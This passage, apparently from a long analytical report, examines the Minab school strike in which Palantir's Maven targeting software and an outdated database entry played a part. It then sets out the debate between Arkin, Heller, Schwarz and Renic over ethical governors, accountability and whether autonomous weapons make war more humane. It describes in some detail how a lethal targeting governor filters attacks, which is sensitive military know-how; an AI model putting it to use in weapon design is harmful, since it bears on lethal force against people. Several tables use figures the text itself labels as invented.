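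Reports about the imagery are hard to reconcile. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, citing The New York Times, says that targeting officials used seven-year-old pictures that did not show the school. But pictures from 2019 should have shown the pitch that a commercial satellite had photographed in 2018. The pictures may have been older or less detailed than reported, or the people looking at them may have seen what the label led them to expect, in which case newer pictures might not have helped.

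### From the target list to the missiles

The Trump administration wanted an opening attack that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the Guard's navy was high on Centcom's list. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with other candidates, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day. Legal advisers normally review such targets, and a three-star commander usually approves them. No public account names the person who approved this one.

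Two further checks could have exposed the mistake. One was "target vetting", an optional step in which analysts test the intelligence behind a target. Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether the review included vetting. The other was a review by the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, which helped commanders confirm that targets were military and drew up lists of protected sites, according to Michigan Public (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut these teams by about 90%. Centcom's team went from ten people to one, and no specialist looked at Minab.

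News of bombing in Tehran reached the school that morning, and teachers began calling parents to ask them to collect their children. The provincial governor said the strike happened at about 10:45, but a father told The Washington Post that he arrived at about 11:20 and was waiting at the door when the first missile hit. Officials cited by Bloomberg say that two Tomahawk missiles struck the building and its grounds. The Associated Press could not establish how many munitions hit the school.

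| Who counted | Deaths | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital doctors, on the day | At least 108 bodies | Associated Press |
| Iranian state media, in the following days | About 150, then 168 | Associated Press |
| Iranian state media, by 11 March | At least 175 | The Washington Post |
| Airwars, a London research group, by early July | 157 to 168 | Associated Press |
| Bloomberg, in September | More than 150, including at least 123 children | Los Angeles Times |

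Airwars' count is the most reliable because the group identified 157 of the dead by name. They were 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults, including 26 staff members and five parents. Totals above 170 come from early Iranian statements.

### The inquiry

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial military review also pointed to US responsibility (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). President Trump nevertheless suggested that Iran might have fired the missile, although Iran has no Tomahawks. In July he said that nobody would ever be able to say what had happened.

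Officials told Bloomberg in September that the full report had been nearly complete for months. In October, Hegseth's advisers were planning to withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. By comparison, the Pentagon accepted responsibility for a 2021 drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in less than a month.

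The House's draft of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand over its report on the strike within 30 days of completing it, but Congress had not passed the bill by mid-November, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). That month a Republican congressman, Thomas Massie, introduced eight articles of impeachment against Hegseth. One accused him of ignoring laws on minimising civilian casualties and cited Minab, according to The Korea Times' *What are the impeachment articles facing Pete Hegseth?* (2026). KPBS's *Acting Navy Secretary hearing offers glimpse of military oversight targets* (2026) reports that the impeachment attempt failed. The Pentagon had not published its findings by early December.

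In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission said the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued in March that the strike broke the duty of precaution even if nobody meant to hit a school. American officials reply that the United States does not target civilians, which does not address the criticism that it failed to verify the target.

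### Whether AI selected the school

AI did not find the site or classify it as military. The classification was years old and had once been correct. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that the United States had spent decades developing targets for a war with Iran, and that it would be surprising if this facility had not already been on a list. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas planners would have chosen a fixed compound like this one in advance.

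Maven may still have affected how soon the site came up for attack. The Washington Post's sources said that it suggested targets, ranked them by importance and issued coordinates. A program that ranked targets without checking their labels would have scored the school highly, because the database listed it as a Guard facility and the Guard's navy was a priority. Better ranking would not have corrected the label, and might have moved the school further up the list.

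This is an inference, because nobody has published the site's score or explained how Maven produced it. Human Rights Watch, citing The New York Times, says that Centcom officers created the coordinates from the outdated data. In that account, the software played a smaller part than in the Post's. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) concludes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack a school. That is fair, but Maven could have contributed without making that decision.

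### How much time each target had

A thousand targets in 24 hours works out to 86 seconds per target only if a single team checked every one during the attack. Twenty teams working without pause would have had about 29 minutes for each, and staff may have vetted many of the targets before the war.

The table shows how much these conditions matter. It uses the reported sizes of Centcom's civilian-harm team, but the number of teams, the two weeks of preparation and the ten-hour days are invented.

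| Who reviews 1,000 targets | When | Time for each target |
|---|---|---|
| One team | During the first 24 hours | 86 seconds |
| 20 teams | During the first 24 hours | 29 minutes |
| 20 teams | Two weeks beforehand, ten hours a day | 2 hours 48 minutes |
| Ten civilian-harm specialists, each working alone | Two weeks beforehand, ten hours a day | 84 minutes |
| One civilian-harm specialist | Two weeks beforehand, ten hours a day | 8 minutes |

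A shortage of time explains only part of the failure. An analyst with a recent, clear picture of the school could probably have seen within a few minutes that something was wrong. Even 29 minutes would then have been enough, if looking for such changes was somebody's job.

The officials said the order for an overwhelming attack shortened the time for finalising targets. Three people familiar with vetting told The Washington Post that older targets may not have been rechecked, given the speed and scale of the operation. Maven saved commanders hours in preparing target lists, which they could have spent checking the entries again, but they were under orders to strike a great many targets quickly. Political leaders and commanders chose that tempo, which AI helped to make possible.

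### People, old data and the system of work

Albergotti's sources, who spoke in March, blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite images. Wes Bryant, who advised the Pentagon on targeting and civilian harm until 2025, told The Intercept (2026) that the strike was a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He added that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, so he was partly blaming the institution.

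Others put more weight on how the Pentagon had organised the work. Officials who spoke to Bloomberg described an accumulation of small decisions. A former Pentagon official told the Associated Press that the bombing was a natural result of the staff cuts and Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. The cuts also stopped one office from updating the lists of protected sites. Bryant, who worked there, said the lists were already known to be out of date, so part of the problem predated Hegseth.

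The two explanations are compatible. Human error and disconnected databases explain why the entry was wrong, while the haste, the cuts and the reliance on Maven explain why nobody corrected it before the strike. On the second point, Bloomberg's sources probably knew more than Albergotti's, because they had worked on the inquiry. But they were anonymous, and the published report could contradict them.

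### Whether better software would have caught the mistake

Albergotti argues that AI probably would not have made this mistake, because an internet search or a closer look at the satellite pictures could have revealed the school. The military already had software that compares pictures taken at different times, but a reviewer normally had to notice an anomaly before asking for a comparison. Linking the analyst's tool to the target database would have been even simpler, and a warning such as "possible school, noted 2019" would have given the next reviewer a reason to look again.

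Some Centcom personnel thought Maven already flagged old or inconsistent intelligence, but the officials could not say why they thought so. A Palantir spokesperson said that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and points out inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said the function had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many.

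To illustrate how long such a check might take, suppose that 5 of 1,000 targets are really civilian sites, and that the software flags 90% of these but also 10% of the correct targets. It would raise about 104 warnings. If a team needed half an hour to investigate each one, 20 teams could investigate them all in under three hours, a small delay given that planners had weeks to prepare for the war.

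But only four or five of the 104 warnings would concern a civilian site. A reviewer who has dismissed 20 false alarms may dismiss the next warning too, particularly if a school appears on the map beside a real base. Connected software would have made it much more likely that someone noticed the school, but somebody would still have needed the time and authority to take the target off the list.

### Experiments on automation bias

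Automation bias can lead a person to follow bad advice from a machine (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission). Centcom's misplaced confidence in Maven, as the officials describe it, would be an error of omission.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 West Point cadets for errors of commission and compared them with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university. The public group came from an earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries.

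Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They did five practice rounds, then ten test rounds with time limits of 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received a recommendation from what was supposedly an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and decided at random whether its advice was right.

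Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was correct, the cadets switched to a wrong recommendation 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. Looking only at rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as age and skill in the practice rounds, Kahn and colleagues estimate that the cadets did so 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

The paper also reports that both groups failed to follow correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. That figure probably overstates distrust of AI, because it counts every failure to switch after correct advice and, judging by the number of rounds, seems to include participants whose first answer already agreed with the AI. Still, rejecting a machine's advice can be as dangerous as trusting it. By the paper's account, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting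 their combat system's correct identification.

The cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested, and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference. The paper treats the effect of the testing description as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which is reasonable, since good testing normally makes a system more reliable. In the experiment, however, the description gave no indication of whether the advice was right. Trained people may therefore trust a tool because someone has assured them that it works, and in a real headquarters that assurance could come from a superior or a supplier.

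The study is good evidence that, on a simple task, these cadets resisted bad advice better than similar young people did, but it is weaker evidence that military training was the reason. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was more familiar. Fewer than half of the cadets invited completed it, and cadets are not yet officers.

The study also differs from Minab in more important ways. Participants could check the easier answers against a guide, while a reviewer with an old picture and an old label may have had nothing that contradicted the machine. Participants were not tired or under pressure from a superior to produce a thousand targets, and their wrong answers killed no one. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the design could not measure errors of omission. They also cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently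 accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. If that also holds for targeting staff, a tool's good record could make its rare mistakes harder to notice.

Researchers could test the problem more directly by giving working targeting staff a long list with a few outdated entries hidden in it. They could vary the deadline and whether the software issued warnings, then count how many outdated entries the staff caught.

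### What human approval guaranteed

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, said in March that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Nothing in the published accounts of Minab contradicts him. By those accounts, people ran the approval process for the strike, and the missiles hit the place the US military had decided to attack.

The approval step guaranteed that someone had the authority to stop the strike, but not that this person knew what the building was or that anyone had checked the database entry against a recent image. This falls short of meaningful human control, because the approver evidently didn't understand what the strike would hit and, nine months later, nobody has publicly answered for it.

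### The evidence for a commercial cause

The known causes lie mostly inside the government. The administration demanded the large opening attack, Hegseth cut the civilian-harm teams, and public agencies maintained the database. No published account says that Palantir urged Centcom to skip a check or told its staff that Maven would find outdated intelligence.

A weaker link is possible. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government is primarily responsible for data quality, but that users often come to understand a tool differently from how its contract describes it. Several former senior military officials now work for Palantir, some of them inside Centcom's headquarters, where they keep the software running. They were well placed to correct any false belief about what Maven could do, if they knew of it, but their presence does not show that they encouraged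 one.

Palantir was able to add a check for faulty intelligence within months, which suggests that it could have built one before the war. A company can show a buyer that its product is fast more easily than it can show that the product prevents mistakes, so it has a commercial reason to work on speed first. But the Pentagon was also asking for speed, and it could have ordered the check itself.

The Pentagon's deputy secretary ordered that Maven become a program of record on 9 March, four days after Reuters reported that US forces were probably responsible for the strike. The inquiry had barely begun and could not yet have established whether Maven had contributed. Officials may have planned the move long before, and it served their wish for faster operations as well as Palantir's business. Centcom's staff training on Maven and the Pentagon's list of required functions would be better evidence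 than the order of whether anyone had promised or requested a check for outdated intelligence.

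## The claim that algorithms can make war more humane

Armies adopted most of the software in the earlier cases to find and strike targets faster. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, instead set out to write software that would stop a weapon from firing. He proposed the work in 2006 to the US Army Research Office, which funded it for three years, according to Communications of the ACM. His team built an "ethical governor", a program that blocks an armed robot's attack unless the attack satisfies coded legal and military rules. Arkin believes that robots restrained this way could one day obey the law of war better than soldiers do.

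### How the ethical governor works

The name comes from the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine running within safe limits. Arkin's governor sits between the software that chooses a robot's actions and the controls that fire its weapons. Each time that software proposes an attack, the governor works through four steps:

1. It turns sensor data and mission information into statements such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital". The robot must also be surer of its identification than a threshold that people set before the mission.
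2. It compares these statements with a list of prohibitions from the law of war and the mission's orders. A single violation blocks the attack.
3. It looks for an order that requires the attack, such as an instruction to engage enemy convoys. Without one, the robot holds its fire even if the target is lawful.
4. It searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that would destroy the target with the least harm to civilians and buildings. A table sets how much harm is tolerable for a target of that importance, and if every combination exceeds the limit, the governor blocks the attack.

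The governor shows the operator which rule blocked an attack. Operators can override rules, but changing the ones that encode the law of war requires two-key permission.

The team tested the governor on a simulated drone. In one test, the drone found enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as protected cultural property. In another, a convoy had stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor rejected every weapon release point that would damage the hospital or the flats. It allowed an attack from a point that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, because the convoy's importance was 2 on a scale of 5 and the table permitted "low" collateral damage for such a target.

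Arkin's team invented the values in that table for the demonstration, so a real army would have to supply its own. The team also assumed that the robot could reliably tell combatants from civilians, and acknowledged that this was a major assumption. A governor that relied on the American target database would probably have allowed the strike on the school in Minab, because the database listed the site as a military facility.

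### Why a robot might behave better than a soldier

Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* gives six reasons to expect robots to behave better than soldiers. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold fire until the target is confirmed, whereas a frightened soldier may shoot first. It can carry better sensors than human eyes and ears. It can also combine information from more sources than a person could in the time available. Engineers can design it to have no fear or anger. It can avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already expect. Arkin thinks this contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner. A robot working alongside soldiers could also report any abuses they committed.

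His evidence of how soldiers behave comes from a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office. About 10% said they had mistreated civilians, by damaging property or by hitting or kicking someone without need. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect. 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent civilian. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat civilians as those with low levels.

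These figures are good evidence that training alone does not make soldiers obey the rules. They are weaker evidence for replacing soldiers with robots, because an armed drone replaces a pilot or an artillery crew, not the soldier who kicks a civilian. The worst mistakes of pilots and artillery crews often come from bad information. Nothing in the published accounts of Minab suggests that anybody acted out of rage or panic.

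Arkin also compares the actual behavior of soldiers with the behavior he hopes robots will achieve. He admits this, calling the remaining problems "daunting" and saying it was too early to know whether the project would succeed. One of the unsolved problems he lists is how to tell combatants from civilians, which the rest of the design depends on.

### Heller's comparison with real soldiers

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, thinks that critics of autonomous weapons mistakenly compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls his emotions (*The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, 2023). Psychologists have found that stress, tiredness, noise and prejudice all distort judgement, and soldiers in combat face them together.

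Heller explains his test in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), a later reply to his critics. A state may use an autonomous weapon in a particular kind of combat only if it proves that the weapon can comply with the law there at least as well as soldiers can. Suppose that soldiers at a checkpoint wrongly fire on 3 of every 1,000 civilian cars and a machine would fire on 2. The machine would pass, although it would still kill innocent people. The same machine might fail in a crowded market. Heller expects machines to pass in the air and at sea long before they pass in dense cities, where they may never pass.

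Heller also argues that the law requires less understanding than critics suppose. An enemy soldier in uniform is usually a lawful target whatever he is thinking, and one who wants to surrender has to show it, for example by raising his hands. Software could apply such rules by recognising objects and gestures. Heller accepts that some cases need human judgement, such as two boys playing with toy guns.

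Elke Schwarz, whose work on venture capital was discussed earlier, and the military ethicist Neil Renic think Heller judges the machines too leniently. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), they argue that the comparison should use the systems armies have, in the way armies use them. They cite a report that people working with Project Maven could approve as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds.

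They also traced two of Heller's accuracy figures to companies. One, 94.78% for recognising objects, came from Malong Technologies' marketing material. The other, "nearly 95%" for detecting weapons, came from a Patriot One promotional video for a product that looks for concealed guns in places such as shopping malls and hotels. Even if that product were right about 95% of armed people and 95% of unarmed people, most of the people it flagged would be unarmed in a town where 20 people in 1,000 carried guns. For every 1,000 people, it would flag 19 who had guns and 49 who didn't.

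Heller conceded that sellers' predictions deserve scepticism, but answered that bad data and unrealistic tests are a problem for soldiers too. An army can put a machine through far more practice situations than a soldier, and no exercise can reproduce a soldier's fear of death in combat. These are fair reasons to expect machines to improve faster than people, but they don't show that machines will improve enough.

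Heller's test is good but hard to apply. Marta Bo, a lawyer who also replied to him, pointed out that good statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. She added that many states are combining people with machines, so comparing one against the other doesn't reflect what is happening. The article *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* suggests a better comparison, between people using autonomous weapons and people using ordinary ones. An army could give both groups the same practice cases, some with misleading data, and count how often each attacked the wrong target.

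### An unjust war fought lawfully

Even a machine that passed Heller's test would leave open whether its owner should be fighting at all. The argument runs:

1. A war is just only if there is a good enough reason to fight it.
2. A governor affects how a force attacks and has no effect on the reason for the war.
3. Therefore a governor cannot make an unjust war just.

Suppose a country invades a neighbour to seize its oilfields, and all of its robots comply fully with the law of war. The robots spare civilians, but they kill thousands of soldiers defending their homes. The robots' compliance with the law does not justify the invasion.

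Arkin can accept all of this, because he says his work mostly concerns conduct in war, not the decision to start one. His best reply is that civilians need protection whichever side is in the right. The people of an invaded country are better off if the invader's robots spare them. The objection therefore refutes anyone who defends a war by pointing to its precise weapons, but it gives an army no reason to leave out the governor.

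### When force becomes easier to use

A more practical worry is that humane weapons might lead to more fighting:

1. Governments use force more readily when it costs them less.
2. Autonomous weapons lower the cost, because they put fewer of a government's own soldiers at risk and may kill fewer foreign civilians.
3. Governments with such weapons will therefore use force more often.
4. If the number of attacks grows by a larger factor than the harm from each one shrinks, total harm rises.

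Heller considers the weakening of political restraint on war the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons, and he thinks critics have understated it. They usually mention only that fewer of a country's own soldiers would die. He cites experiments in two Western countries in which support for military action also fell as the number of foreign civilian deaths rose. A weapon that spares civilians would therefore weaken this restraint as well.

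Barack Obama described something similar in the American drone programme. He said that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy" and that he had to impose reforms, as Renic and Schwarz report in *Crimes of Dispassion*. His remark supports the third premise and also shows that a government can notice the problem and tighten its own rules.

Total civilian deaths from strikes equal the number of strikes multiplied by the deaths per strike. The figures below are invented.

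| Strikes | Civilian deaths per strike | Total civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8 | 80 |
| 150 | 0.4 | 60 |
| 200 | 0.4 | 80 |
| 300 | 0.4 | 120 |
| 300 | 0.2 | 60 |

A weapon that halves the deaths per strike reduces total deaths only if the number of strikes less than doubles. If 100 strikes with the old weapon cause an average of 0.8 deaths each, the total is 80. With the new weapon, 200 strikes would also cause 80 deaths, and 300 would cause 120. In general, total deaths fall only if the number of strikes grows by a smaller factor than the deaths per strike shrink. A weapon that cut deaths per strike by 90% would therefore save lives only if its owner carried out fewer than ten times as many strikes.

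A seller or a ministry can therefore truthfully say that a weapon halves civilian deaths per strike even as total civilian deaths rise. The total also depends on the number of strikes, which can change quickly. In the first 35 days of the war in Gaza, Israel's daily rate of strikes was more than twice that of its earlier wars there, though the new targeting software was only one of the reasons.

The calculation leaves out deaths from other causes, such as hunger, disease and enemy shelling. The best reply from defenders of fast weapons is that quicker strikes might prevent some of these deaths by ending a war sooner. This argument is stronger when the other causes are killing more people. In the example, the extra strikes kill 40 more civilians. If the other causes kill 20 civilians a month, the war has to end at least two months earlier to offset those 40 deaths. If they kill 200 a month,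 it has to end at least six days earlier.

The claim that faster strikes shorten wars is much less certain. An enemy can disperse, hide or buy similar weapons. American commanders in Vietnam measured progress by counting enemy dead, and the United States still lost the war. NATO won quickly in Libya in 2011, but the country then collapsed politically, so the short campaign didn't end the harm.

Heller also argues that sniper rifles, high-altitude bombers and guided rockets, like autonomous weapons, protect soldiers and so make force easier to use, yet hardly anyone wants to ban them all. A ban on autonomous weapons would also force a country defending itself, such as Ukraine, to send soldiers where it could have sent machines, risking their lives in order to restrain politicians. This is a strong argument against a ban that rests only on the fear of easier war. It doesn't make the fear unfounded,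 and Heller himself expects that more humane weapons could make war more common.

Some of the extra attacks might also do good, since a government that would not risk its soldiers to stop a massacre might be willing to risk robots. The objection therefore applies most strongly to governments that already use force too readily, and those governments are unlikely to buy fewer weapons in response.

### Judgement and calculation

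The third objection would apply even to a weapon that reduced total deaths:

1. Killing a person can be right only if someone who understands the value of a life judges that particular case.
2. Software applies rules and estimates probabilities without understanding what a life is worth.
3. Therefore it is wrong to let software select the people an army kills, even if it makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

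Heyns (2017), a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called killing by autonomous weapons "death by algorithm". He argued that a robot's autonomy is not comparable to the autonomy that lets people act as free moral agents. The person it targets has no human to appeal to for mercy.

Heller answers that the people who wrote and activated the machine's instructions have decided to kill, and the machine only carries out those instructions, such as "fire if the image matches the database with more than 95% probability". Militaries have long used weapons like this. Since the 1960s, helicopters have carried the Mark 46 torpedo, which searches for any submarine within range. Soldiers in a firefight do not usually reflect on the value of life either, because most are trying to survive. If a machine would kill fewer civilians, Heller thinks it is ethically problematic to reject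 it for the sake of the killer's state of mind.

Schwarz and Renic reply that setting rules in advance is different from judging a case as it happens, particularly when software searches for people using criteria much broader than the sound of a submarine.

In Arkin's taxi example, a person did judge that a target of importance 2 justifies low collateral damage, as Heller would point out, but they did so in an office, before anyone knew about the convoy or the taxi. If the taxi driver had been taking a patient to the hospital, nobody would have weighed that fact. Making the judgement in advance hardly matters for telling a tank from a lorry, because the answer is the same in the office and on the road, but it matters a great deal for proportionality, which depends on the circumstances of each attack.

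Heller correctly objects that a principle like the first premise cannot be disproved, whereas his own forecast about machines can turn out to be wrong. This is a weak criticism, because no experiment could disprove the principle that people should keep their promises either. A better test of the premise is whether its supporters would accept its consequences. If a machine would kill 10 civilians where soldiers would kill 100, they must be willing to tell the families of the other 90 that human judgement was worth those deaths. Some may be, but many people who find the premise appealing would not.

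### The accountability gap

When a soldier murders a prisoner, a court can punish the soldier. The philosopher Robert Sparrow and others have argued that when an AI weapon makes an unexpected lethal decision, there may be nobody whom a court could fairly hold to account. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can answer for the wrongful deaths it causes.
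2. An autonomous weapon can kill wrongly in ways that its programmer, operator and commander neither intended nor foresaw.
3. It would be unfair to blame any of them for such a death, and pointless to blame the machine.
4. Therefore an army may not use such a weapon.

Heller accepts that such gaps will occur but argues that human soldiers create the same gaps. International criminal law generally requires intent, knowledge or recklessness. A soldier who honestly mistakes an ambulance for a tank has committed no war crime, even if the mistake was grossly careless. A bombardier is not guilty if an unexpected wind carries bombs into a village. A ban on every weapon that might kill without anyone being guilty would cover nearly all weapons, so the first premise is too strong as it stands.

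He adds that many supposed gaps in responsibility turn out not to exist. If a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones, the officer who launched it may not have known this could happen, but a programmer who knew about the fault and said nothing could be guilty. An operator who keeps using a weapon after it has attacked the wrong people can't claim to be surprised when it does so again. A commander can also be liable when nobody can identify the culprit, as long as the culprit belonged to a group under the commander's control.

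Software may also provide a better record of an attack than soldiers' memories do. A weapon can log what its sensors detected, which rule it applied and who activated it. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a prototype that advises operators about their responsibility before a mission. The governor's design requires someone to accept responsibility before the robot may use lethal force. If armies worked this way, investigators could learn more about a robot's attack than they usually can about a firefight.

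But records help only if someone examines them and is free to report what they contain. After the strike on Minab, investigators could apparently trace the mistake to a database entry, yet the Pentagon had not published its findings nine months later. The army that fired the weapon usually holds the logs, and the supplier may be the only one able to interpret them. A supplier that leaves responsibility for each strike to its customer, as Palantir does, has little reason to disclose that its programmers knew of a fault.

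If someone need not be guilty of every wrongful death, the objection depends on how often nobody is held responsible. Every war has a few unexplained deaths. But if an army used machines whose errors nobody could foresee for most of its attacks, deaths for which nobody answers could become normal, and commanders would have less reason to prevent them. Heller agrees that what matters is whether machines produce such cases more often than soldiers do. Good logs would help people determine this, provided those outside the army could read them.

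### What systematic killing does to people

Arkin wants to remove the passions that lead soldiers to commit atrocities. Renic and Schwarz point out that people have also carried out some of the worst killing in history calmly, as a matter of routine. Their argument has four parts:

1. Systematic killing sorts people into categories and divides the work into routine steps.
2. Sorting people in this way makes them seem less than human, and routine makes those who carry out the work less likely to question it.
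3. Autonomous weapons intensify both effects.
4. They are therefore likely to weaken restraint in war, even if they remove anger and fear.

Renic and Schwarz borrow part of their explanation from the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who found that people's inhibitions against violence weaken when an authority approves it, when the work becomes routine and when they stop seeing the victims as human. In Vietnam, American commanders measured success by the number of enemy dead, and troops came to treat anyone in loose black clothing as a possible enemy. Officials first justified the later drone programme as a way to kill confirmed terrorists "at the highest level", but standards slipped as the killing became routine. An intelligence source said that analysts saw the person under surveillance as just a "selector". Renic and Schwarz also discuss the Nazi camps, but say they do not regard autonomous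 weapons as morally equivalent to the camps.

The best reply is that written rules can resist this kind of erosion. A soldier's idea of who counts as an enemy can gradually broaden without anyone noticing, but a governor's rules change only when somebody edits them, and Arkin's design requires special permission to change the legal ones. Arkin also lists pressure for a high body count, which a machine doesn't feel, among the causes of war crimes.

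Even if a machine doesn't feel pressure, the people who set its threshold for identifying targets do. Israeli officers in Gaza reportedly lowered the threshold on days when they were short of targets. A two-key rule, which requires two people to approve a decision, would help only if those two people were under less pressure than everyone else.

Most of the historical evidence comes from people using categories and quotas, not from autonomous weapons, so the third premise is a prediction. Research on drone crews could support either side. Heller cites studies in which drone crews suffered far less post-traumatic stress than soldiers in close combat, along with a pilot who compared the work to a bloodthirsty video game. He uses this to argue that many people already feel little distress when they kill remotely, so little would be lost by replacing them with machines. Renic and Schwarz could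 read the same findings as a sign that distance dulls people's reactions to killing, and that more distance would dull them further.

### Software in the decision to go to war

Armed forces might also use AI before a war starts, to advise leaders on whether to fight. In *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, Renic (2026) considers two principles that seem well suited to calculation. The first is that a state should not go to war without a reasonable prospect of success. The second discourages limited uses of force, such as a single missile strike, when they are likely to grow into a wider war.

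Renic admits that people have a dismal record on both. Leaders have repeatedly overestimated their chances, and anger, fear and the wish for revenge have started wars that nobody could win. In 2022 many Russian and Western experts expected Ukraine to collapse quickly. A program without pride or a grudge might warn a leader against a hopeless war.

He still thinks the hope is largely misplaced. A forecast of success needs a definition of success, which for Ukraine might mean recovering Crimea, regaining the land lost since 2022 or surviving as an independent state. Each would have a different probability, and choosing between them is a political decision. Data on tanks and budgets also leave out morale, will and luck. In Libya, a program would probably have correctly predicted a quick NATO victory, but it might have drawn attention away from what would happen to the country afterwards.

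Renic also worries about "action bias", the tendency to act when doing nothing would be wiser. Goalkeepers facing a penalty, for example, usually dive although they might do better to stand still. A leader shown five military options on a screen, each with a percentage beside it, may see waiting as a failure to choose. The nuclear war games between language models, described earlier, are another reason for caution.

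His argument is convincing about the choice of aims, but less so about forecasts. The experts who misjudged Ukraine also failed to measure its will to fight, so the difficulty of measuring it doesn't show that software would do worse than people. Researchers could compare the two by asking officials and models to forecast the same crises and checking the results later. If the models did better, a leader would be foolish to ignore their forecasts, provided that people had decided the aims of the war. Renic recommends leaving enough room in the process for political, legal and moral argument, even if that slows it down.

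Such a tool could also make governments even more willing to use force. A forecast of a short war with few civilian deaths makes it politically easier to start one, and the forecast may be wrong.

### What the objections establish

The debate often conflates two claims that can both be true: that no algorithm can make war morally acceptable, and that some algorithms may reduce harm within a war.

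| Objection | No algorithm can make war acceptable | Some algorithms may reduce harm within a war |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful conduct does not justify an unjust war | Supports this for wars without a just cause | Leaves this untouched |
| Easier force leads to more force | Gives indirect support, since humane weapons may encourage needless wars | Accepts less harm per attack but questions whether the total falls |
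| Judgement is not calculation | Supports a narrower claim, that killing by algorithm is wrong | Leaves this untouched |
| Nobody may be answerable | Supports the same narrower claim, if someone must answer for every wrongful death | Leaves this mostly untouched, though unexplained errors are harder to correct |
| Systematic killing weakens restraint | Gives little direct support | Challenges this over the long run, if the prediction is right |

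The strong thesis has an exception, because just war theory also requires that a war's expected harm not be out of proportion to the good it would do. Suppose a government is about to massacre 40,000 people, and the only way to stop it is a war that would kill 50,000 civilians. The cause is good, but the war would do more harm than the massacre. If better software reduced the expected deaths to 5,000, it might make the war acceptable.

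An algorithm can therefore remove one objection to a war that already has a just cause, but it can't provide that cause. This exception matters because leaders tend to believe their cause is just. They most need an honest estimate of the harm, but a supplier or a general who wants the war has a reason to make that estimate low.

The weaker claim is plausible, but the evidence for it is still thin. Arkin tested his governor in a simulation with invented weapon data, and Heller's case is largely a forecast. Their opponents have not shown the claim to be false either. They give good reasons to expect more attacks and looser standards, but both depend on how governments use the software.

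### Whether the sellers' interest counts against the claim

Companies gain if people see their weapons as humane. A ministry that wants to strike faster can then say it is also protecting civilians, and staff or investors who dislike arms sales may drop their objections. Schwarz and Renic complain that people with a direct financial interest have filled the debate with exaggerated claims.

Companies have a commercial interest in making this claim, so their word is weak evidence for it, but the claim may still be true. Suppose that 30% of targeting products reduce civilian harm and that every seller says its product does. After a buyer hears the claim from a seller, the chance that the seller's product reduces harm is still 30%.

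Whether a seller publishes its test results can be more informative. Suppose that 80% of the companies with good products publish their error rates, while only 20% of the others do. A product then has a 63% chance of being good if its maker publishes the rates, and about a 10% chance if it doesn't. Withholding the rates is therefore evidence against the product, particularly when the maker could easily have published them. A maker may have an innocent reason to withhold them, since an enemy could exploit a published weakness, but a ministry can ask to see the figures in private.

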